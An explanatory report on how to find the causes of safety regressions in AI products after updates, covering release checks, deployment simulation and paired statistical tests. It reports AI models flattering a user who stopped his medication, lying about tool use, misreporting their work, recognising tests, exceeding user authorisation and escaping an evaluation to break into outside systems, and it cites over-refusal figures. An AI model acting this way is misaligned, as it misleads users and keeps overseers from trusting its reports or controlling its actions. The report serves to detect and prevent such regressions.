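# Finding the causes of safety regressions in AI products after updates

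## What a safety regression is and where it can arise

A safety regression is a safety-relevant behaviour that is worse after a change to an AI product than before. The term comes from software engineering, where a regression is a function that stops working after an update. AI products such as ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, change often. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had released five major updates to one model, GPT-4o, in about a year, many of which combined several smaller adjustments to training. Companies also rewrite the instructions around a model, add features such as memory, and replace the software that runs it. Any of these changes can make a product more likely to help with something dangerous or to turn away a person who needs help.

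Sometimes the company catches the problem before customers do. OpenAI called off the October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about which steps of a task it had taken, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026).

### Behaviour, baseline, population

To claim a regression, an investigator has to fix a behaviour, a baseline version and a population of requests. Write *p*(*v*) for the share of requests, drawn from that population, on which version *v* shows the unwanted behaviour. The update brought a regression if

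Δ = *p*(new) − *p*(old) > 0.

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates technology for children, compared ChatGPT before and after August 2026, when OpenAI launched a version for teenagers. The behaviour was replying to a young person in crisis without giving a hotline number, and the baseline was the ChatGPT that teenagers had used until then. For the population, the testers wrote 390 messages about mental health, and three child psychiatrists picked out the 201 that called for a crisis response. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that a hotline number appeared in 33% of the replies before the launch and 23% after it, so Δ for the missing number was 10 percentage points. References to a specific medical or mental-health professional fell from 68% to 58%. "ChatGPT became less safe" would still be too coarse a summary, because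 in one test the new version declined to give a minimum calorie count, which the testers counted in its favour.

OpenAI disputes the findings. In a statement to the Los Angeles Times for *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), the company said that most of the testing may have ended before the new parental controls were fully active. If so, the testers measured an incomplete version of the safeguards, at least for parental alerts.

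Whether an update counts as a regression can depend on which earlier version it is compared with. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the updated version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but fewer than the August model. A model's name may also not identify the version someone used. After OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant an August model in ordinary ChatGPT and a July model in Codex, the company's programming product. ChatGPT subscribers could also adjust how much effort the model put into a reply.

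### What resembles a regression

Some failures discovered after an update were already present before it. However much a laboratory tests a model, certain faults surface only in the full range of real use (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). To check whether a failure is new, a company can send the same request to the old version. If the old version fails just as often, Δ is zero and the update did not cause the failure. This works only if the company has kept a copy of the old version that still runs.

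A new attack on an unchanged system is not a regression, because only the requests have changed. Somebody has found a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, and others copy it. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) puts adversarial misuse and "instability under change" in separate risk categories, each with its own tests. It also recommends sorting through successful attacks and turning some of them into repeatable test cases. Once a team has turned an attack into a test case and fixed the weakness behind it, the return of that weakness in a later version is a regression.

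Some changes that users dislike are intentional. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would stop giving details of the weapons used in mass attacks and of how to obtain them, but would still help users understand the social background and recognise warning signs, according to Chip.pl's *OpenAI dba o bezpieczeństwo czy po prostu umywa ręce?* (2026). If ChatGPT now refuses a historian's question about these weapons, it is following the policy. If it also began to refuse questions about warning signs, that would be a regression, because OpenAI said it would still help with those. Telling the two cases apart requires a written statement of the intended behaviour.

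One update can bring both intended and unintended changes. OpenAI meant the October version of GPT-6 Luna to be briefer and less flattering, and its replies to health questions became about 12% shorter. The same update brought an unintended drop in its score on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle mental-health situations, which fell from 51.73 to 48.68, according to Infobae.

### Two directions of error

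A product can err by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, so an investigator needs two rates:

- harmful compliance rate = harmful requests answered ÷ all harmful requests
- over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests

A model that refused everything would have a harmful compliance rate of zero but be useless. Harmful compliance and over-refusal can also change separately. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) has figures for Llama, Meta's family of open models, on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. Over-refusal rose from 6.62% for Llama-2-7B to 8.61% for Llama-3.1-8B while harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%, so a team tracking only harmful compliance would have missed the rise in over-refusal.

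*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares older and newer releases of models that handle images as well as text. The newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, while Alibaba's newer Qwen model refused more often. Claude's low harm scores came partly from its high refusal rate. A fall in refusals is therefore weak evidence of a safety regression by itself, because the update may have loosened a safeguard or corrected an overcautious one.

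An update can change how often a model behaves unsafely or refuses harmless requests without changing its weights. In *Enmo Safety* (2026), an automated loop proposed extra instructions for an unchanged model, Claude Haiku 4.5. One added clause cut refusals of harmless requests from 33.3% to 26.7% and left unsafe behaviour at 1.1%. Two other clauses would have raised unsafe behaviour to 2.2% and 3.3%, and the loop's acceptance test rejected them.

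### The path of one request

Suppose a man who has talked to a chatbot for weeks writes that he feels well again and asks whether he can stop taking his prescribed medicine. The interface sends his message to the model along with his settings, including how long the model should reason before it answers. Anthropic reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it lowered the default for that setting in Claude Code, its programming assistant, in March 2026, and that users complained the product had become less intelligent. Those complaints were about coding, but a model that reasons for less time about a medical question might also miss a danger it would otherwise have caught.

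The product then puts its system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in front of the message. If an update adds a line requiring short answers, the model could leave out the warning about withdrawal symptoms. Next, the product adds memory, stored notes from earlier conversations, which may record that he dislikes his doctor. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

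The product selects which model answers a question. According to Chip.pl, ChatGPT estimates users' ages from how they write and what they discuss, and moves users it estimates to be under 18 into a teen mode. Paying subscribers who use up their message allowance get GPT-6 Luna instead of their usual model. If OpenAI changes either rule, the same question can reach a model with different safety behaviour even though no model has changed.

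The chosen model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, turn all this text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An update to the weights can make the model more likely to agree and less likely to be cautious. Serving software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In August 2025, a fault in Anthropic's serving software sometimes excluded the most probable token (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025). Anthropic reported degraded quality and did not describe a safety failure, but the same fault could in principle exclude the first word of a warning.

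The model may call a tool, such as a web search, which a program called the harness runs. A new tool brings outside text into the conversation, and that text can contain instructions that override the product's own, an attack known as prompt injection. Finally, an output filter checks the draft reply and may block it. Raising the score at which the filter blocks a draft lets more of the harmful drafts through, even if nothing else changes.

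Some safeguards act only after the chatbot replies. OpenAI told Engadget that its employees review flagged conversations before the company alerts a teenager's parent. A longer review queue would delay these alerts and weaken the safeguard, even if the chatbot's replies stayed the same.

These steps fall into three layers. The model layer is the trained weights and the data, rewards and procedures that produced them. The serving layer is the software and hardware that run the weights and select each token. The product layer is everything around the served model: the system prompt, settings, memory, tools, filters, model selection and interface. A model-side cause lies in the model layer, and a product-side cause lies in either of the other two. Other authors divide systems differently. Zhou divides a system into guardrails, prompt orchestration and the surrounding application, which all belong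 to the product layer here. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses "model safety regression" for harmful updates to a model's parameters and to its policy prompts, although the prompts are part of the product layer here.

### How training produces the weights

Developers first pretrain a base model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This gives it language and general knowledge but no consistent way of responding to users. They then use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to imitate good responses written by people or existing models. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

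The signals measure different things, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI says that the set of signals and their relative weighting shape the behaviour that results. In its simplest form the total reward for a response is a weighted sum,

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …,

where each *r* is one signal's score and each *w* its weight. Take two invented replies to the man with the medicine. A signal for sound advice gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering reply 0.5, and on that signal alone candour wins. Now add a signal for user approval, which gives them 0.4 and 0.9, and weight the two signals 0.6 and 0.4. The candid reply earns 0.64 and the flattering one 0.66. Training will now favour flattery, and nobody has touched the signal for sound advice.

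### Five rival explanations

When a safety measurement gets worse by more than chance can explain, the cause may be in the model, serving or product layer. It may also be in who uses the product and how, or in the grader and logs that produced the measurement.

The first three are very hard to tell apart from outside a company. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 programming prompts through several Claude models on Anthropic's website, three to five times each. Sonnet 4's database function passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They think this hints at a silent change in Anthropic's infrastructure, but the evidence is thin, since they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. They acknowledge that an outside developer cannot tell whether new weights, new safety policies, a changed serving system or randomness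 caused such a difference.

A shift in use can raise the number of failures even if the product hasn't changed. If requests fall into groups, and group *k* makes up a share *s*ₖ of traffic and fails at rate *p*ₖ, the overall failure rate is the sum of *s*ₖ*p*ₖ over all groups. Suppose conversations about personal crises fail 5% of the time and everything else fails 0.5% of the time. If crisis conversations grow from 2% to 6% of traffic, the overall failure rate rises about 30%, from 0.59% to 0.77%, even though each group fails as often as before. OpenAI observed a similar shift in 2025, when people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. This is why the definition of a regression holds the population fixed. A company may still have to act on the extra failures, but rolling back the latest update would not remove them.

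The measurement can also change. In September 2026 OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, its set of health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. The model stayed the same. In *Enmo Safety*, a platform error deleted one row from a test of 90 cases. Each version had one unsafe result, but 1 in 89 is slightly more than 1 in 90, so the acceptance test registered a decline in safety and rejected a harmless instruction.

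### Why the root cause is often several things

Published incidents seldom have a single root cause. Two changes may each be harmless alone but harmful together. Tests of each change by itself would then find no problem, and undoing either one would make the symptom go away. OpenAI's early assessment was that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model markedly more sycophantic, was a case of this kind. In a similar case at Anthropic in 2025, engineers removed an old workaround that they believed they no longer needed and exposed a deeper bug it had been hiding, so the symptom depended on both the bug and the removal.

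Changes can also overlap without interacting. Anthropic traced the 2026 complaints about Claude Code to three separate changes, which reached different users on different dates. Together they looked like one broad, erratic decline. An investigator who stopped after finding one change would have left the other two in place.

Finally, a safety regression reaches users when pre-release checks fail to catch it. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes how, in the GPT-4o case, a new reward signal overpowered the primary rewards and there was no evaluation for sycophancy before release. The missing evaluation let the model's flattery reach the public, though it did not cause the flattery. A team that fixes only the reward signal could therefore still release a model with a similar fault.

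### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what the public knows about such causes comes from the companies' own accounts. They hold the records. OpenAI itself writes on its alignment blog that the most informative evidence about how frontier models behave is often available only to the laboratories that built them, because users' conversations are private. Companies also decide which incidents to describe and how fully, and an outside reader cannot rerun their tests. Independent testers can show that a product's behaviour has changed, as Common Sense Media tried to do, but they cannot open the system to see why. (The institute that ran its tests gets part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation.)

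Several of the most detailed accounts are about quality rather than safety. Anthropic's 2025 report covers misrouted requests and stray foreign characters in English answers, and its 2026 report covers a programming assistant that became forgetful. These reports are good evidence of how engineers find a cause in a complicated system, but they don't establish that Claude became less safe.

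## Checks before release and how a worse version passes them

When OpenAI explained GPT-4o's sycophancy in May 2025, it also described how it checked new versions before release. Its engineers test many small training adjustments separately, combine them into one candidate model and evaluate it for launch. The April 2025 candidate passed these checks even though it was worse than the version it replaced.

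### What each check can detect

In offline evaluations, the candidate answers fixed sets of questions before any customer uses it. OpenAI's evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Both the old and new versions can answer the same questions, so a lower score can't come from a change in what people ask. However, these evaluations can miss problems that nobody thought to test for. A candidate can do well on every question and still congratulate a man on giving up his medicine if none of the questions covers that situation.

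A blocking safety evaluation is a test that can stop a launch. In 2025, OpenAI's mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, though the company also tested answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. It also had tests for hallucination (stating invented things as fact) and deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to block releases. A new version could therefore be more deceptive than the last and still launch.

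Even on subjects that safety tests cover, test scores and failure rates in real use can move in opposite directions. OpenAI builds one of its standard test sets, Challenging Prompts, from real requests that earlier models handled badly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on this set with failure rates in ChatGPT. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate of unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the test set but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real use. Neither model failed any test prompt about extremist content, so the scores could not reflect an increase in real use from 0.1 to 2.0 failures per 100,000 replies, though that increase is based on a handful of cases. Prompts that earlier models failed are good for checking that old failures haven't returned, but they are a small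 and unusual part of what people ask.

Expert testers can notice problems that no test question covers. At OpenAI, experienced model designers spend a long time using the candidate model, which staff call a "vibe check". These designers know the Model Spec, the company's written statement of how its models should behave. A tester can report that the model has started to gush but usually can't say how often, so the report is easy to set aside when the numbers look good.

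In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the model misbehave. In 2025 OpenAI did this for frontier models and for models that introduced risky new product features, so it probably would not have red teamed a routine personality update. For GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI retried jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks. This kind of red teaming is poorly suited to finding harm to someone who only wants sympathy, because the attacker is trying to make the model break its rules.

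The last check is a small A/B test, in which some customers get the candidate and the company compares their reactions with those of customers on the current version. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. This is the first check in which real people bring real problems to the model, but an average over all of them can hide serious harm to a few. Suppose 2% of conversations are about personal crises, and approval falls from 80% to 60% in those but rises from 80% to 84% in the rest. Overall approval is then 0.98 × 84% + 0.02 × 60% = 83.5%, and the update looks like a success. Sycophancy can make the figures even more misleading, because a person in crisis may also prefer the reply that agrees with them.

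### GPT-4o in April 2025

The April candidate combined changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

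Two changes can pass separately and fail together. In the example of the man who wants to stop his medicine, the invented scores for the candid and the flattering reply were 0.8 and 0.5 for sound advice, and 0.4 and 0.9 for user approval. The first change adds the approval signal, this time with a weight of only 0.3 against 0.7 for sound advice. The totals are 0.68 for candour and 0.62 for flattery, so training still favours candour. The second change gives the model memory, which lets the flattering reply appeal to the man's dislike of his doctor. His approval moves to 0.2 for candour and 1.0 for flattery, but this doesn't affect the reward if training has no approval signal. With both changes the totals are 0.62 and 0.65, so training favours flattery, even though a team that tested the changes one at a time would have approved both.

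OpenAI's account does not include its real weights or an experiment that removed the changes one by one, so its explanation is plausible and comes from people who had the records, but it is unconfirmed.

The offline evaluations of the candidate generally looked good, including most of those on behaviour. None of the release checks measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o. Researchers at the company were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but this work was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about the change in its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy.

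The small group of users who tried the candidate in A/B tests also seemed to like it. But these results were weak evidence on this fault, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests counted the same kind of rating. A model trained this way can be expected to get good ratings whether or not its advice has improved.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few testers felt uneasy. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff watched early use over the following two days, and by Sunday, April 27, they saw that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback to the earlier GPT-4o, which took about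 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI acknowledged that this sycophantic update raised safety concerns, because the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

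The brief also reports that Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". A system message is a system prompt, so McLaughlin was describing a fault in the product layer. In its longer account, OpenAI instead attributes the behaviour to changes in training, says memory made it worse in some cases, and mentions the system prompt only as part of the remedy.

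If McLaughlin was right, the model alone doesn't fully explain the incident. He didn't say in his statement how large the effect was, and a faulty reward could also have contributed. The recovery doesn't show whether the flattery came from the system prompt or the weights, because an instruction to be less flattering can suppress flattery that comes from the weights, and returning to the earlier version may have restored an earlier system prompt along with the earlier weights. In its account, OpenAI reports no test of the new weights with the old system prompt, which would have helped to separate the two effects. McLaughlin's statement also matters for release checks, because a team that tests new weights without the system prompt they will launch with isn't testing the product that users will get.

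After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to let concerns about hallucination, deception, reliability and personality block a launch, even when A/B results were good and the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could try some versions early. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that outsiders could not verify whether OpenAI had made these changes. Some later documents show wider testing. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report for an October update, has sections on hallucination, deceiving users and cases that users had flagged, but the presence of these sections does not show whether a bad result would stop a release.

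### Simulating a release

The April evaluations depended on people foreseeing what might go wrong. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, describe a method that depends on this less, because it uses conversations people have already had. They call it deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
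2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Write a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, fix its instructions, and count how often it marks a reply as a failure. This share is the forecast for the candidate.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

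If *X* is the candidate and *Y* the current model, *r*(*X* → *Y*) is *X*'s failure rate on conversations sampled from *Y*'s users, and *r*(*Y* → *Y*) is *Y*'s failure rate when it answers the same conversations again. The difference between the two rates estimates Δ, the size of the regression, with the population of requests held fixed.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5, with personal identifiers removed. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, help with violence and lying about tool use. They slightly refined the categories for misaligned behaviour from *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, a December 2025 post by Williams, Raymond and Carroll on OpenAI's alignment blog.

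The simulation was much better than Challenging Prompts at showing whether a problem would grow or shrink. Where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Its record on individual behaviours was uneven, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
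|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

These forecasts would have given a team good warning that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tool use about three times as often as GPT-5.2. They also predicted that emotional reliance and delusional beliefs, the two categories closest to what went wrong with GPT-4o, would become slightly less common, but both became more common.

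Overall, the simulation also did not beat the simple guess that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. It came closer than that guess for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. So it is most useful when something has changed substantially, which a team can't know beforehand. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also not made entirely in advance, because the researchers improved their test software and revised the forecasts after the model's release, though before looking at how it had behaved in use.

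### Calculator hacking

The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking, a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched. For example, a user who asks what a subscription costs per year might get a figure that the model calculated by multiplication but presented as though it came from a website. The user would then trust the figure more than they should.

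Williams and colleagues later simulated the release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that their automatic search would have found the fault before launch. This is limited evidence that the search would find other faults, because this one was fairly common and is the only significant new kind of misalignment they know of in ChatGPT during the period. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from the simulation, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

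To find out why forecasts failed, the researchers measured two sources of error. First they had GPT-5.4 answer real GPT-5.4 conversations again in the test environment. The model and the conversations were the same, so any change in the failure rate had to come mainly from the environment. Then they compared this failure rate with GPT-5.4's rate on conversations from GPT-5.2's users, which isolated the effect of using older conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the real product perfectly, the worst forecast would still have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software in ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this.

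They do not trace calculator hacking to a reward signal or to training data. In a second experiment, described in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) gave GPT-5.1 conversations from 2023 and 2024, long before the fault existed. Calculator hacking appeared about as often as in real use. A change in what people ask is therefore an unlikely cause, and the fault more probably came with the model or the tools around it.

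### Public conversations as a substitute

Those older conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to share what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll wanted to know whether researchers without access to OpenAI's private records could use WildChat to simulate a release. They drew about 100,000 conversations at random, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour.

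For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimates were wrong by a factor of roughly three on average. Across all five models, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Estimates this accurate can distinguish a common fault from a rare one, but they can't detect a moderate regression. In 63.9% of comparisons in a related test by Williams and colleagues, WildChat data correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, compared with about 50% for guessing.

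The estimates were much worse for the six categories most relevant to agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), which include lying about tools, calculator hacking and falsely claiming to have finished the work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these categories than for the others. This is hard to reconcile with the same post's average error of only 3.6-fold across eight misalignment categories, six of which are the agentic ones. They don't explain the difference, so the finding that the agentic estimates were worse is more reliable than the 37-fold figure. Worse estimates are to be expected here because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and few involved anything like an agent's work.

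### Tests that the model recognises

A worse version can also pass because it recognises the test and behaves better than usual. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every kind of traditional test as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of transcripts from real use. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". In simulated deployments, signs of evaluation awareness appeared at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Simulation is therefore a fairer test of ordinary behaviour, though it doesn't remove the problem.

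Agents are harder to simulate realistically. An agent's next step depends on files, websites and services that may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an untested model act on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They then had another model try to pick the real run from a pair. With these resources, it picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, the figure was 11.6%.

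OpenAI used a simulation of this kind before releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the simulation covered more than 54,000 internal tasks in Codex, and the new model produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Simulation still cannot reliably catch very rare failures. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Simulations based on old conversations may also never test a new model's new abilities.

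### GPT-6.1 Astra, a launch that testing stopped

OpenAI called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026, because of problems found in its tests. One problem was that the model reported its own work inaccurately. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it also sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, or turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and for communicating about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

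OpenAI already knew to look for this behaviour because in July its agents had escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond what the user authorised. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its product safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But a perfect score on one such test is not conclusive, because the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in the institute's own simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

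GPT-6.1 Astra had improved by becoming less inclined to give up before finishing a task. Jain said that it was difficult to make a model push through obstacles and also keep within its limits. Training for persistence is therefore a plausible cause of the regression, but OpenAI had not established this when it cancelled the launch, and said it would investigate. The cancellation is separate from an incident on September 20, when an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI said that incident involved a different model.

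On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead of GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) repeats the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 but does not explain what caused that model's behaviour. The new version also had regressions. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had also found it less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted when it refuses high-risk requests.

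OpenAI cancelled one version partly because it was less honest about its work, and two months later released another that was also less candid in at least one respect. The second regression may have been smaller, or the company may have judged the model acceptable overall. A test that detects a regression stops a launch only if the company decides the result is bad enough. According to the report, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which makes it harder to trust that the two models' similar scores on the other alignment tests reflect similar behavior.

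## Telling a real regression from noise

Two versions of a product almost never have exactly the same failure rate on a test, even if the update made the product neither better nor worse. Before a team holds back a release or looks for a cause, it has to work out whether the difference is bigger than chance would produce.

### Why two runs of the same version differ

AI products usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe reply on one run and an unsafe reply on the next. If a version fails a prompt 10% of the time, two runs of that prompt will give different results 18% of the time, even though nothing has changed. A pass followed by a failure has a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1), and so does a failure followed by a pass.

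Developers can remove most of this randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks something other than the most probable token. Some variation remains even at zero, because rounding errors differ slightly between runs. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Llama-3.1 8B answered 25,282 benchmark questions twice with the same command. About 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong, but accuracy moved by only 0.02 percentage points because the switches in the two directions almost cancelled out. With different hardware or a different serving setup, up to 2.8% of answers switched. These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so the figure for a safety test may be quite different, but a team can measure it by running the test twice on the old version and comparing the results.

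Chance also enters through the choice of prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts is a sample of what people might ask, and another equally good sample would give a somewhat different failure rate. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls this variation "data noise" and uses "prediction noise" for the variation between replies to the same prompt. Rerunning the same prompts reveals only prediction noise, so a team that gets nearly the same score in five runs has learned little about how much the score would change with other prompts.

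### New failures and fixed failures

A new failure is a test case that the old version handled acceptably and the new version does not. A fixed failure is the reverse. If a test has *N* cases, *b* new failures and *c* fixed failures, the change in the failure rate is

Δ = (*b* − *c*) / *N*.

An average score can improve even when an update causes many new failures, as long as it fixes more. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) report that Alibaba's Qwen3 was about 4 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5 on average across their tests. But when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, and Qwen3 answered "howler monkey". Failures vary much more in severity in a safety test than in an accuracy test, so fixing ten mildly rude replies doesn't make up for one new reply that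 encourages suicide.

A team may also want to know how much behaviour changed in either direction. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a drift statistic for this, the probability that two versions produce different outcomes on the same request:

*D* = Pr[*g*(old, *x*) ≠ *g*(new, *x*)].

Here *x* is a request drawn at random and *g* is the type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. If the only outcomes are pass and fail, the estimate of *D* is (*b* + *c*)/*N*. A high value means there are many changed cases to inspect, but the changes may be improvements. *D* also misses some regressions. If the old version gave good medical advice and the new one gives bad advice, both outcomes are "answered", so *D* doesn't count the change. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring correctness as well. Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments.

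*D* can reveal little about harm, because two versions of a model can have almost the same *D* when only one has regressed. Kübler and colleagues tested two versions of Llama-3.1 8B that used 8-bit numbers to save computing power. One gave a different result from the original on 8.7% of questions and was just as accurate. The other, which compressed the model's stored record of the text it was processing, gave a different result on 9.0% and was 0.79 percentage points less accurate, far more than chance would explain.

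### The paired test

Suppose a team runs 1,000 safety prompts through both versions. The old version fails 20 and the new one fails 32. There are 18 new failures and 6 fixed ones, which leaves 14 that both fail and 962 that both pass. So the failure rate rises by 1.2 percentage points (Δ), and the two versions' results differ on 2.4% of prompts (*D*).

An unpaired comparison uses only the totals, as if each version had answered its own separate set of prompts. The average failure rate is 2.6%, so the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance difference) is

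√(2 × 0.026 × 0.974 / 1,000) ≈ 0.71 percentage points.

The observed difference is 1.2 ÷ 0.71, or about 1.7 standard errors. If the versions were equally safe, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 9% of the time. This probability is the *p*-value. At the usual 5% threshold, the team would conclude that it had not found a regression.

The paired test, which McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the 24 prompts whose result changed. If the versions were equally safe, each changed prompt would be as likely to be a new failure as a fixed one, and the probability of 18 or more new failures would be 0.011. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives *p* ≈ 0.023, so the same data now count as evidence of a regression. Kübler and colleagues don't double it, because they are looking only for deterioration. That choice makes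 the test more sensitive, but a team should make it before seeing the results.

Pairing helps because some prompts are much harder than others. A devious prompt may defeat both versions and an easy one neither, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the team compares results prompt by prompt. The unpaired calculation treats it as noise. The same totals of 20 and 32 failures could have come from very different sets of changes:

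| New failures | Fixed failures | Failed by both | Exact paired *p* |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 0 | 20 | 0.0005 |
| 18 | 6 | 14 | 0.023 |
| 30 | 18 | 2 | 0.11 |

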